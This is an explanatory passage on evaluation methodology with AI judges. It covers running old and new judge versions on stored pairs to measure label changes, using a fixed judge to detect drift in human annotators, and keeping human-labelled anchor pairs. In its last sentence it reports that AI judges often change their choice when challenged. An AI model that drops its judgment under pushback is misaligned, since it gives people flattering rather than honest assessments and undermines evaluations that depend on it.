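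Replacing an AI judge with a new version can change every label at once. The developer can measure this change accurately by running both versions on the same stored pairs, if the old version is still available. The same study shows how easily this can go wrong, because it could not run earlier Claude models through its interface and did not record which dated versions of the OpenAI models it used.

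A developer who keeps one AI judge unchanged can also use it to check for drift in human annotators. If human and AI preferences shift together when a new model arrives, the answers have probably changed, but if the gap between them grows, the annotators may have changed. The gap could also grow because the judge handles the new model's answers badly, so the developer would still need people to label anchor pairs. AI judges often change their choice when challenged, as the choice-blindness experiments showed, so the developer should record the judge's first answer.
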